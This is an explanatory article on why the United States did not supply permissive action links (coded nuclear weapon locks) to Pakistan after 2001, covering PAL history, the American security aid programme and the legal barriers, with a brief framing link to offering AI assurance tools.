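# Why Pakistan did not take American nuclear weapon locks after 2001, and what this implies for offering AI assurance tools

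## What is a permissive action link, and why did Pakistan's arsenal raise the question of supplying one?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States ordered PALs for its weapons in Europe in 1962 and improved them over the following decades. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and, as far as outsiders could tell, still had no comparable lock when al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Over the next several years, the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but this help did not include PALs. American lawyers and officials objected to sharing them, and Pakistani officers suspected that an American device could hide a way to disable or track their weapons. It is uncertain whether the United States ever made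 a formal offer, because most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials and later interviews. A government that offers AI assurance tools (software, hardware or procedures for testing, monitoring or restricting an AI system) to a state that distrusts it could meet the same suspicion.

### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it and must never detonate in any other circumstances, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. Insiders call this the always/never rule. "Use control" refers to the devices and procedures, including PALs, that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

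Meeting either demand makes the other harder to meet. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a weapon that can fire immediately is more likely to go off through error or misuse. Adding safeguards gives an enemy a better chance of destroying or disabling the weapon before anyone can fire it. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as writing that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible". A state can make its weapons more likely to fire when needed by letting local commanders fire on their own judgement once a crisis begins, but Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that such early delegation endangers stability between rivals.

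The American military often put readiness ahead of locks. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in a survey of the open literature that the navy long did without PALs on its weapons at sea. Capture was unlikely there and communication with submarines was difficult, so the navy relied on keys and procedures that involved most of the crew. Bellovin also repeats the claim that the Pentagon set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros, which would have meant that the locks restrained nobody. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile.

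A PAL is designed to stop a person who has the weapon and intends to use it, not to prevent accidents. To prevent accidental explosions, American designers rely largely on isolating the detonation system from stray electricity. They must keep the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

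### From the coded switch of 1962 to Category F

American officials first had allies in mind. American inspectors who toured NATO bases around 1960 found German and Turkish aircraft on alert with live nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to an account Bellovin quotes, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

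The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, quotes officials as saying the locks were meant to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to lock them. In June 1962 he committed the government to buying devices for all weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The work was evidently unfinished in March 1963, the date of the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The early PAL let one state decide whether the weapons on another state's aircraft would work.

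A 1961 memorandum by Agnew describes the basic design. A small coded receiver sits in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon, and a cable connects it to a socket nearer the surface. The receiver controls a switch that keeps the weapon's arming circuits broken until the right code comes through the socket. The switch then closes, and the weapon can go through its ordinary arming sequence.

The code unlocks the weapon but does not fire it, and having the code is not an order to use the weapon. American procedure uses one message to unlock a weapon and a separate one to authorise its use, which must be authenticated as coming from the President. The officers who command individual weapons do not hold the codes, which are kept at a higher level of command. A crew that turns against its government, or a gang that overpowers the crew, therefore cannot arm the weapon.

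Later PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The journalist David Sanger (2009), in *Nuclear-armed Jihadis*, compares this to a cash machine swallowing a bank card, except that small explosions then wreck the inside of the machine. With the most advanced types, only a weapons plant can rebuild the warhead.

The public lists of PAL types run from Category A to Category F and differ on details (some give Category A a five-digit code). Bellovin's version, which leaves out a Category E, looks roughly like this:

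| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | 3, later 4 digits | Mechanical; later versions let two people hold half the code each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 digits | Similar switch for bombs, which an aircrew can operate from the cockpit; later models limit the number of tries |
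| Category C | 6 digits | Disables the bomb after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | Separate codes for unlocking groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to D with a longer code; at least partly electronic |

For anyone considering giving a PAL away, the lock's position in the weapon matters more than the length of its code. Designers attached the first PALs to the weapon's electrical circuitry, but soon recognised that a skilled thief might bypass such a lock without learning the code. They therefore placed later PALs deep inside the weapon and enclosed the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. Breaking through the skin ruins the weapon. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began work on this approach in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it could work. Category D and F weapons use the finished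 design. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, whose 1987 study of nuclear control Bellovin quotes, report the belief that even someone with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code.

An early coded switch is almost a separate part, so a supplier could hand over the switch or its drawings and learn fairly little about the weapon that would hold it. A Category F lock is part of the warhead's design, and two states probably could not fit one without discussing the inside of a warhead, which would reveal secrets of one or both. People without access to classified information can only guess how much a PAL reveals about the weapon around it. The Columbia University survey suggests that the lock itself probably contains little that is sensitive, but that the tamper-resistant skin is "another matter".

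American weapons may carry other devices besides the PAL. The Department of Defense handbook lists command disablement, which lets a person deliberately put essential components out of action, and active protection, which detects an attempt to reach those components and destroys them automatically. Neither is in every weapon. Bellovin mentions one reference that suggests some PALs have a remote disabling option, but he offers no confirmation.

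The United States was slow to install PALs on its own weapons and to replace its simpler locks. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no PAL. In 1981, mechanical combination locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. Washington evidently judged a modest lock better than none, which bears on whether an older design would have been worth offering to Pakistan.

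### Pakistan's weapons between the tests and the attacks

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan replied with six tests on 28 and 30 May. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) cites seismic estimates of about 10 kilotons for the 28 May explosions and 5 for those on 30 May. The tests succeeded, but Pakistan did not yet have a working nuclear force. General Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan from 1999, later said that its nuclear capability was still not operational that year, because exploding a device is different from delivering one to a target.

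The army then chose Khalid Kidwai, an artillery officer, to organise the protection of the new weapons. He came to head the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the military body that has managed Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and its security since the tests. By Sanger's account, Pakistan's leaders feared that the West would press them to give up their handful of weapons if it saw no system to keep them safe. Kidwai therefore had to hide the arsenal from India and the United States while persuading both that it was in responsible hands. He also had to learn from American experience without showing the Americans how to neutralise the arsenal. He had seen the Americans withhold nuclear knowledge before, as a student at the US Army's artillery school in Oklahoma in 1979. He told Sanger that he and the other foreign officers went on trips to Washington or elsewhere whenever the instructors turned to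 nuclear weapons.

In October 1999 Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government and Musharraf took power. Nobody died and the army stayed united, but Todd Sechser warned in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) that in a later upheaval, rival factions could race to seize warheads as symbols of authority, and terrorists could steal one in the confusion. An Islamabad newspaper had reported that April that the Prime Minister held final authority to launch. Sechser argued that without coded locks this authority was merely symbolic, because nothing in the weapons would stop a soldier who ignored it. He suggested that Washington consider declassifying early versions of its safety mechanisms for India and Pakistan to use. The idea of supplying locks was therefore in print almost two years before the attacks of 2001.

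In 2000 Pakistan created the National Command Authority, a council of civilian and military leaders that controls nuclear policy and use, with the SPD as its secretariat. On most accounts, Pakistan's main physical safeguard in those years was to keep its weapons de-mated, with warheads stored apart from missiles and aircraft, or the weapons themselves kept in separate parts. The Pentagon reported in 2001 that Pakistan "probably" stored them in component form. Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist closely involved in the weapons programme, said in 2016 that they were kept in three or four parts in three or four places. But Sechser wrote in November 1999 that, according to US government sources, both India and Pakistan had placed nuclear devices on ballistic missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Musharraf's later statement and the Pentagon's assessment.

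De-mating is itself a form of use control. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual for the American forces, lists removing critical components and storing them separately among the accepted measures, alongside PALs. A thief or rebellious officer who gets into one store gets only part of a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, separate storage creates more places to break into and may make it easier to steal the fissile core, the uranium or plutonium that is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The protection also ends once someone orders the weapons assembled, which the Pentagon thought Pakistan could do fairly quickly.

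### What Washington feared after 11 September

Much of the American worry was about people. From the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a secret purchasing network for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, and he later used a similar network to supply Libya, North Korea and Iran. The full story came out only in 2004, but the CIA was already worried about Khan after the attacks. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, the CIA officer then assigned to make sure that al-Qaeda had no weapon of mass destruction, told Sanger that the agency's worst fear at the time was that Khan and Osama bin Laden were working together.

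The confirmed contact with bin Laden was through Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had helped build Pakistan's centrifuges and then designed the Khushab reactor, which was to produce plutonium for weapons. Mahmood held eccentric views on science and the Koran, and told associates that the Pakistani bomb belonged to the whole Muslim community. He left the nuclear programme in 1999, after his superiors demoted him or pushed him into early retirement (accounts differ), and founded a charity for relief work in Afghanistan. In August 2001 he and a fellow retired scientist, Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, spent several days there with bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri.

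What passed between them is still unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service, the talks covered the infrastructure a weapons programme needs, details of bomb design, and devices to scatter radioactive material. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, called the intelligence on the meeting "frustratingly vague". It included a report that the men discussed a simple firing mechanism and that a senior al-Qaeda figure displayed a canister. The canister may have held some nuclear material, but almost certainly none that could be used in a bomb. Musharraf told Tenet that "men in caves can't do this". Pakistan detained and questioned both scientists and put them under house arrest in 2002, but never prosecuted them, since a trial might have exposed its secrets. Kidwai has maintained that the affair was overblown and that nothing reached al-Qaeda.

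He may be right about the outcome, but the Americans were concerned that the meeting could happen at all. It took place about three years after Kidwai began his work and involved a man whose views had already alarmed his colleagues. If the SPD could not keep a known radical with years of inside knowledge away from bin Laden, officials in Washington had reason to wonder about serving staff whose views nobody had noticed.

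Pakistan's response to the attacks added to the uncertainty. As the United States prepared to attack the Taliban in Afghanistan, whom Pakistan had supported until then, Musharraf reportedly ordered the arsenal moved to at least six secret new locations. The Congressional Research Service connects the move to a fear that Washington might strike Pakistan's nuclear sites if Islamabad refused to help. Musharraf later said that protecting those assets was one reason he sided with the Americans. Moving the weapons made them harder for the United States to find, presumably in part by design, but it also took them out of fixed, guarded stores when American officials most wanted to know where they were. Even in 2009, Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal.

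A PAL would have addressed only some of these fears. A lock inside a warhead cannot stop a retired engineer from sharing what he knows, shut down a purchasing network, or protect a fissile core stored separately. It could help greatly once Pakistan assembled its weapons and moved them from the SPD's stores to field units. War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, describes the purpose of PALs as protecting warheads in storage and transit. Pakistan is most likely to assemble and move its weapons in a crisis with India, and a senior Bush administration official told Sanger in 2008 that extremists might provoke one to draw weapons out of their bunkers and within reach. In 2002, within months of the attacks, India and Pakistan came to the brink of full-scale war, although no report emerged that Pakistan had fitted its warheads to missiles or aircraft.

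## What did the roughly $100 million of American help consist of?

The money bought equipment for guarding nuclear sites, training for the people who worked in them, and advice on vetting staff. This help addressed several dangers that a PAL could not. The details are less certain because Washington kept the programme classified, Pakistan played it down, and most published accounts rest on one newspaper article.

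David Sanger and William Broad published that article in The New York Times on 18 November 2007. According to a summary in Business Standard's *US spent $100 million to help Pak secure its nukes*, they cited unnamed current and former senior officials and wrote that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years and hidden it in secret parts of the federal budget.

### Who ran the programme and what it cost

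Joshi and Kassenova's *Cooperative Threat Reduction and Pakistan* traces the programme to October 2001, when Secretary of State Colin Powell offered help with nuclear security on a visit to Islamabad. According to Grotto and Hammer's *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan*, officials from the State Department and the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, designed the programme.

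The American help may have expanded contacts that began before the September 11 attacks. Grotto and Hammer write that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure command codes for its arsenal. NBC News' *U.S. program to protect Pakistan's arsenal*, a television report from February 2004, also describes a liaison committee but dates the secret work to after the attacks.

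Most published totals are close to $100 million, largely because they repeat the figure in the Times article. Jeffrey Lewis's *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (2010) cites that article for its "approximately $100 million" for training and equipment, and Joshi and Kassenova's "about $100 million" also comes from it. Finlay and Rojansky, writing for the Stimson Center in 2009, say that the government appropriated more than $100 million between 2001 and 2007. Not all of that money was necessarily spent, and the total includes measures against nuclear smuggling. A week before the Times article, The Washington Post had reported "tens of millions of dollars" worth of intrusion detectors, identification systems and similar equipment (cited in Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security*). The Post's figure may leave out training and construction.

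The United States openly gave Pakistan some helicopters and night-vision goggles, and Lewis could not tell whether the $100 million includes such gifts or only the equipment that went to the SPD. None of these accounts breaks the total down into equipment, training and building work. The total averages about $16 million a year over six years. Lewis puts the programme at about one per cent of all American aid to Pakistan over the same period.

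### Equipment, training and vetting

The United States supplied fencing, intrusion detectors, electronic surveillance and identification systems for the sites. Lewis adds portal monitors, which detect radioactive material as people or vehicles pass through a gate, and accounting equipment, which helps managers notice if uranium or plutonium goes missing. Helicopters and night-vision goggles presumably helped guards patrol and reach a site under attack. According to the Times, the equipment was meant to protect nuclear material, warheads and the laboratories at the centre of A. Q. Khan's smuggling.

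Other American programmes focused on Pakistan's borders. At Port Qasim in Karachi, the United States installed radiation monitors and scanners for shipping containers, and a Pakistani alarm station monitored the readings. Pakistan was also the second-largest recipient of American aid for export controls in fiscal years 2003 to 2006. Grotto and Hammer treat these measures as separate from the secret programme, although they resemble the anti-smuggling work included in Finlay and Rojansky's total.

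Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, did most of the training. By Lewis's count, it had trained about 200 Pakistanis by 2010, who went home and taught others. The programme followed the design of Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that had helped Russia and other former Soviet states secure or dismantle their weapons since the early 1990s. The United States also paid for a training centre in Pakistan, which was supposed to open in 2007. American officials told the Times that year that it was far from finished, and Lewis wrote in November 2010 that it was still not operating.

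The advice on vetting concerned what Americans call a personnel reliability programme, meaning ongoing checks on the loyalty and mental stability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Grotto and Hammer say the United States provided the model for Pakistan's programme. Lewis notes that it appears to pay less attention to drinking than the help Russia received, and more to personal finances and religious attitudes. Joshi and Kassenova think the American contribution went little further than basic guidelines and some discussions.

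This kind of vetting might catch someone like Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood while he still had a job, but the Americans did little about former employees. Joshi and Kassenova found no sign that the United States was helping to keep Pakistan's nuclear scientists employed. Pakistan reportedly asked for help finding new occupations for retired scientists, and the United States was apparently noncommittal.

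### Why the help stopped outside the warhead

None of this equipment has to touch a weapon. American analysts had considered a wider range of measures before the programme took shape. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* describes suggestions that ranged from "guards and gates" at nuclear sites to PALs on the weapons. Lewis states that the United States provided neither PALs nor any other safeguard built into a warhead, and Joshi and Kassenova also conclude that Washington did not transfer PAL technology. Rumours to the contrary began in 2003, but Pakistan denied them and said that it had developed its own locks.

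This limit suited both governments. Unlike a lock deep inside a warhead, a fence works even if its makers never learn where it stands or what is behind it. American rules also favoured equipment for guarding sites. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007), the United States could often share equipment with uses outside nuclear weapons, such as radiation detectors and fencing, but not equipment useful only in a weapon.

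One Pakistani account suggests that Pakistan accepted even less. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had served in the SPD, writes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that the SPD accepted the training in Powell's offer but declined technology transfers, which it considered intrusive or a risk to secrecy, and that Pakistan accepted no further assistance. This is hard to reconcile with the American lists of fencing and detectors, or with the Pakistani Foreign Office's response to the Times article. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reports that the Foreign Office called the equipment for tracing nuclear material "of a basic nature" and necessary to stop smuggling through ports. Perhaps Khan did not count such equipment as technology transfer. He does say that Pakistan was always keen to acquire detectors for its ports and border crossings.

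### What the Americans were able to check

Pakistan set three conditions, according to the nonproliferation expert Mark Fitzpatrick, whom Lewis cites. It would accept no intrusion it thought unwarranted, it would choose the technologies, and the SPD would be the end-user of the equipment. Under the third condition, the Americans delivered the equipment to the SPD and did not learn where it went. They also had no direct access to the sites or the people who worked there, so they would have had to rely on the SPD to tell them whether a given intrusion detector guarded a warhead store or an ordinary army depot.

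The Times reported that Pakistan was often reluctant to show how or where it used the equipment, because that might reveal where its weapons were and how much new bomb fuel it was making. A former official who had worked on the programme complained of long delays and told the newspaper that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". The Congressional Research Service quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had moved from the CIA to head intelligence at the Department of Energy, as saying in 2009 that there was "not a lot of transparency" in how Pakistan spent the American funds.

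American officials also had doubts about how Pakistan used aid that involved no nuclear secrets. In April 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that Pakistan might not have used at least $2 billion of American counter-terrorism money for its stated purposes. That money was separate from the nuclear help and about twenty times as large. Officials worried that Pakistan had spent much of it on weapons better suited to fighting India.

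With no inspections, supervision of the nuclear programme depended on meetings. NBC reported in 2004 that the liaison committee met at least every two months and was spending millions to protect more than 40 Pakistani weapons. Grotto and Hammer describe a "Strategic Program and Development Cell", probably the same committee, which met every two to three months to review the arsenal's security. Kidwai reportedly took part. The American side included people from the National Security Council, the weapons laboratories, the Pentagon, the National Nuclear Security Administration (the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads) and the CIA, whose presence is unlikely to have eased Pakistani fears of espionage.

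The committee may have discussed more than fences and guards. NBC said that the Americans were helping Pakistan to develop secret authorisation codes for the arsenal, a claim that bears on how much the Americans shared about PALs. Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, also pressed General Musharraf to dismiss intelligence officials suspected of ties to the Taliban and to move warheads to safer places. Musharraf's reported dispersal of the arsenal after the attacks may therefore have been partly a response to American urging, as well as to fear of an American strike.

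Closer supervision was politically difficult in Pakistan. In April 2008, reports said that the State Department wanted to station an official at the embassy in Islamabad who would coordinate nuclear matters and have access to the National Command Authority. The reports caused a brief uproar. Joshi and Kassenova take it as evidence of how unwelcome any foreign access to the nuclear complex was.

### Why the programme stayed out of The New York Times until 2007

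The New York Times learned of the programme in 2004 and agreed to a White House request not to publish, as the Reporters Committee's *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program* (2007) recounts. The administration argued that early disclosure could damage the effort to secure the weapons. CJR finds this plausible, because Musharraf faced violent anti-American opposition at home and publicity could have embarrassed him. The newspaper disclosed the delay in the eleventh paragraph of its eventual article, saying it had known details for "more than three years".

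Much of the secret had been reported well before then. NBC described the cooperation in February 2004. In February 2006, Steve Coll wrote in The New Yorker about the sort of equipment on offer, including Kevlar blankets and high-grade fencing, and about the administration's legal arguments over PALs. CJR criticises the Times for staying silent after both reports, which it says deprived readers of a debate about policy and law.

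In early November 2007, the Times told the administration that it was reopening the story because of the political turmoil in Pakistan, discussion of the programme in the Pakistani press and a Pakistani official's public remarks. The White House dropped its objection. A National Security Council spokesman said that details had become known over time and there was "no point" in maintaining the objection. CJR considered the newspaper's explanation weak, particularly because the official's remarks were already a year old. The Times declined to make anyone available to discuss the decision. Its spokeswoman said that the conversations were long ago and hard to separate from others with the White House.

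The day after the article appeared, Pakistan's Foreign Office called it "distorted and exaggerated" but confirmed that the cooperation existed. It described "rudimentary training and ideas to strengthen security and surveillance" and said that Pakistan's red lines had always been clear. Two years later the same ministry denied that any talks on the arsenal's security had ever taken place with American officials. That denial cannot be literally true if Armitage was right when he confirmed on the record, in November 2007, that Americans had spent "considerable time" working with the Pakistani military on the security of its weapons. Joshi and Kassenova point out that open nuclear cooperation with Washington was a serious political risk for a Pakistani government, which gave it good reason to make the help sound small.

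### What the money achieved

Officials who spoke on the record were fairly positive. Armitage said that most observers would call the weapons "fairly secure" and credited Pakistan with sophisticated means of protecting them. Admiral Mullen said in 2008 that, to the best of his understanding, the weapons were secure. In February 2016, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Pakistan was continuing to improve its nuclear security.

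Lewis judges the assistance a success "by most anecdotal measures" and thinks Pakistan substantially reduced the risk of theft or unauthorised use. Anecdotes are probably the best evidence anyone outside the SPD could have, since the Americans could not inspect the sites. But anecdotes cannot separate the effect of American help from that of Pakistan's own reforms, such as the SPD's force of about 10,000 guards. In *Challenges for Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, Naeem Salik, who worked at the SPD from 2001 to 2005, and Kenneth Luongo, a former American energy official, say the collaboration itself led to better training and equipment. Salik was describing his old employer, although he and Luongo also concede that foreign governments still knew little about the arsenal.

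Critics in Washington asked whether the US government had done enough and whether Pakistani secrecy had undermined its help. Foreign Policy In Focus questioned whether the Americans were fit to teach nuclear security, given their poor record in securing their own nuclear complex. Lewis himself worried that the aid could make Pakistan quicker to move its weapons out of their guarded stores in a crisis with India. If Pakistani leaders believed that consulting the Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might disperse them early to protect them from seizure or attack.

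This last objection is speculative, but it follows from the programme's success at securing storage sites. Fences and detectors protect weapons only while they are in storage, and the more American help seemed to expose the sites, the more reason Pakistan had to move the weapons out when danger rose. Lewis therefore advised Washington to respect Pakistan's limits and decide when to end the assistance, because Pakistan needed "only so many guns, guards and gates".

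### Cooperation after 2007

Grotto and Hammer found conflicting accounts of what happened next. Officials reportedly discussed a second phase in November 2007, with more equipment, helicopters and safety devices, but some observers believed that the programme ended that year. Some cooperation evidently continued. In May 2009, American officials reportedly held secret talks with Pakistani officials about sending Pakistani highly enriched uranium to the United States for disposal and destroying dangerous radioactive material. Pakistan denied that the talks had happened. Lewis describes furious editorials in the Pakistani press, including some about a possible "nuclear surrender".

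Sanger's 2012 book, *Confront and Conceal*, describes quieter meetings between American officials and Pakistan's nuclear establishment. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, intercepted Taliban conversations alarmed American officials, although some later thought the eavesdroppers had misunderstood the dialect. Afterward, the two sides met regularly in neutral places such as London, according to the Taipei Times (2012). Dawn's account of the book says the Americans tried to arrange a discreet meeting every three months or so. Thomas D'Agostino, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, and Robert Einhorn of the State Department represented the United States, and Kidwai and his senior staff represented the SPD.

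By about 2013, Pakistan had a training academy for its nuclear guards at Kalar Kahar, which Salik and Luongo compare to the National Nuclear Security Administration's academy in Albuquerque. They credit the SPD with setting it up and do not mention American money, so it is unclear whether this is the centre that Washington had started to finance. At a 2012 summit in Seoul, Pakistan also promised to open a nuclear security training centre for the region.

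The American raid that killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011 made trust harder to maintain. Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment told the Senate in September 2016 that many Pakistanis believed, both before and after the raid, that the United States wanted to take away their nuclear weapons. In his testimony, *Pakistan* (2016), he called this belief "very corrosive" to cooperation on nuclear security. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State still had programmes that could provide direct help, and Dalton urged senators not to risk that cooperation by punishing Pakistan for its conduct elsewhere.

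## Did Washington offer the locks, and did Pakistan refuse them?

Nobody has published evidence that Washington formally offered Pakistan PALs. American officials argued at least twice about giving Pakistan the locks, first after its nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001, but neither debate led to a transfer. Pakistani officers distrusted any American device that would sit inside their warheads. Some writers have combined the American debates and the Pakistani distrust into a story in which Washington offered the locks and Islamabad refused them.

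### The debates of 1998 and 2001

Most of what outsiders know about the debates comes from Sanger and Broad's 2007 New York Times article. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) reproduced its paragraphs on PALs, the American nuclear weapon locks. Sanger and Broad wrote that "atomic scientists" favoured sharing, while officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. After 2001 the Bush administration concluded that it could not share the locks.

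The first debate is poorly documented. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001) reports that after the tests of May 1998, Washington and Islamabad held talks on a range of nuclear issues, including the security of Pakistan's weapons. American officials could have raised locks in those talks, but no account shows that they did.

The arguments for sharing were older than the tests. Lewis cites a 1987 article by Dan Caldwell and a 1993 article by Gregory Giles as the best case for it. Giles wrote about the undeclared arsenals of states that, like Pakistan at the time, had a bomb or could build one but did not admit it. Todd Sechser followed the same line of thought in 1999 when he suggested that Washington declassify early versions of its safety mechanisms.

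The 2001 debate took place in an emergency, and officials contradicted one another about whether they were talking to Pakistan at all. On 30 September two Pakistani officials told The New York Times that American military and intelligence officials had discussed the security of the arsenal with their government. They said Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had also "discussed nuclear safeguards" with Pakistani officials in Washington soon after the attacks. A few days later an unnamed senior official spoke of "lots of meetings" on how to handle the arsenal and said Congress was worried too, in remarks collected by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

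On 10 October a South Asian diplomat told the Arms Control Association that the two governments were still talking about nuclear security. An American official flatly denied it the same day, and a State Department official supported the denial. On 31 October Secretary of State Colin Powell said publicly that Musharraf knew the United States would be willing to help "if he needs any technical assistance". On 11 November Powell said he had spoken directly with Musharraf about the danger of the weapons falling into the wrong hands. The Arms Control Association called this the first official American admission that such talks had taken place since the attacks.

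Powell's remark is the closest thing to a recorded offer, but he did not mention locks, and "technical assistance" could mean anything from a fence to a coded switch. Three weeks earlier, another American official had warned that domestic and international law might limit the kind of help Washington could give. Powell's lawyers would probably have read his promise more narrowly than a Pakistani listener might.

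### The case for sharing

Sanger and Broad reported that many nuclear experts in the American government wanted to offer PALs because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorist groups. A stolen Pakistani weapon could well be used against Indians or Americans, so a lock would have protected the United States as well as Pakistan.

Harold Agnew, the physicist who had toured the NATO bases around 1960 and later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the legal bar ridiculous. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Broad, and Sanger printed the remark in 2009. Agnew named India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He cared most that the people handling the weapons could not use them without proper authorisation, whatever country they served.

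Agnew's experience was with NATO, where the Americans kept the codes and the lock gave them a veto over weapons on other countries' aircraft. Pakistan would have kept its own codes, so an American lock with no hidden functions would have strengthened Pakistan's leaders against their subordinates but given Washington no say. The benefit to the United States therefore depended on who those leaders were. NBC News reported in 2004 that Washington considered Musharraf, despite his flaws, more reliable than the country's Islamic radicals. But he had just survived two assassination attempts, and nobody could be sure who would hold the codes after him.

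PALs were also too slow a remedy for the emergency that had revived the debate. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, judged in *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (October 2001) that security was probably adequate in normal times, but that the fallout from Musharraf's decision to side with Washington might test it severely. That danger could arise within weeks. Even the United States had needed decades to replace the simpler locks on its weapons in Europe. Pakistan had far fewer weapons to fit, but its engineers would still have had to adapt a foreign lock to their warheads and test the result. Fences, guards and separate storage could have helped sooner.

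### What the treaty and the Atomic Energy Act prohibit

In Article I of the NPT, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or control over them. Under the treaty, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so Pakistan, which said it had tested six devices, was still a non-nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan never joined the treaty, but the United States was still bound by its own promise.

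The Arms Control Association summarised this as a restriction on helping such states with their "control over such weapons". On that reading PALs are clearly banned, because their only function is to control weapons. But Article I can also be read more narrowly, as a ban on helping a state gain control of weapons it does not already have. Pakistan already owned and commanded its weapons. A PAL would not have added to their number or power, and would have stopped some Pakistanis from using them. Giles held that sharing might violate the spirit of the treaty but not its letter.

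The spirit of the treaty still mattered to American officials. The NPT depends on states believing that they will lose by building a bomb, and a country that receives expert help with its warheads soon after testing them appears to have been forgiven. Agnew's list shows the difficulty, since he was ready to help even Iran, which had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A government might well hope for the wider acceptance that such help would signal, even if it was unlikely to build a bomb just to get locks. But Washington weakened the objection to offering locks by training the SPD's staff and paying for detectors, which already showed that a new nuclear state could get American help.

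The Atomic Energy Act, the American statute that governs nuclear secrets, posed a separate problem. It restricts data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", which covers a lock inside a warhead, and the government may share such data with another state only under narrow exceptions. The main exception for weapon design requires an agreement that goes before Congress, and the other state must already have made substantial progress on its own weapons and be contributing to a common defence with the United States. Congress wrote this exception in 1958 chiefly to allow cooperation with Britain. Pakistan might have met the progress requirement after 1998, but putting an agreement before Congress would have been difficult while both governments were hiding the programme.

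Neither obstacle was absolute. Congress could have amended the Act, which also allows the government to declassify information whose publication would not endanger the country. Sechser had declassification in mind. A Pakistani engineer could then have read about an early American lock like anyone else. The treaty was harder to get around, because the United States could not rewrite it alone, and Russia or China could use any interpretation Washington adopted for Pakistan to suit their own interests elsewhere.

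In practice, officials ruled out working on the weapons themselves. *US helping protect N-assets* (2004), a Reuters report published in Dawn, quotes a senior American official as saying in February 2004 that the law and the treaty "prevent any direct involvement" with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He said Washington would not "go over the edge" of either. Sanger and Broad noted that the government had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive aspects of nuclear security. That precedent does little to answer the lawyers' objection under Article I, because both countries had tested before 1967, so the ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states did not cover them.

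### What Pakistan might have learned about American weapons

Some officials in the Bush administration feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weaponry from PALs. This fear could be reason enough to refuse, even without a legal objection. According to Sanger and Broad, the same fear kept the Clinton administration from sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s. The ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states did not apply to China, because it had tested a weapon before 1967.

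Supplying the locks might have shown Pakistani engineers how Americans build a warhead, especially if the locks came with the protective skin that modern designs use against tampering. It might also have shown them how to defeat an American lock, which would matter if anyone stole an American weapon. A. Q. Khan's network gave officials another reason for caution, since anything Washington taught Pakistan's weapon engineers might have spread further.

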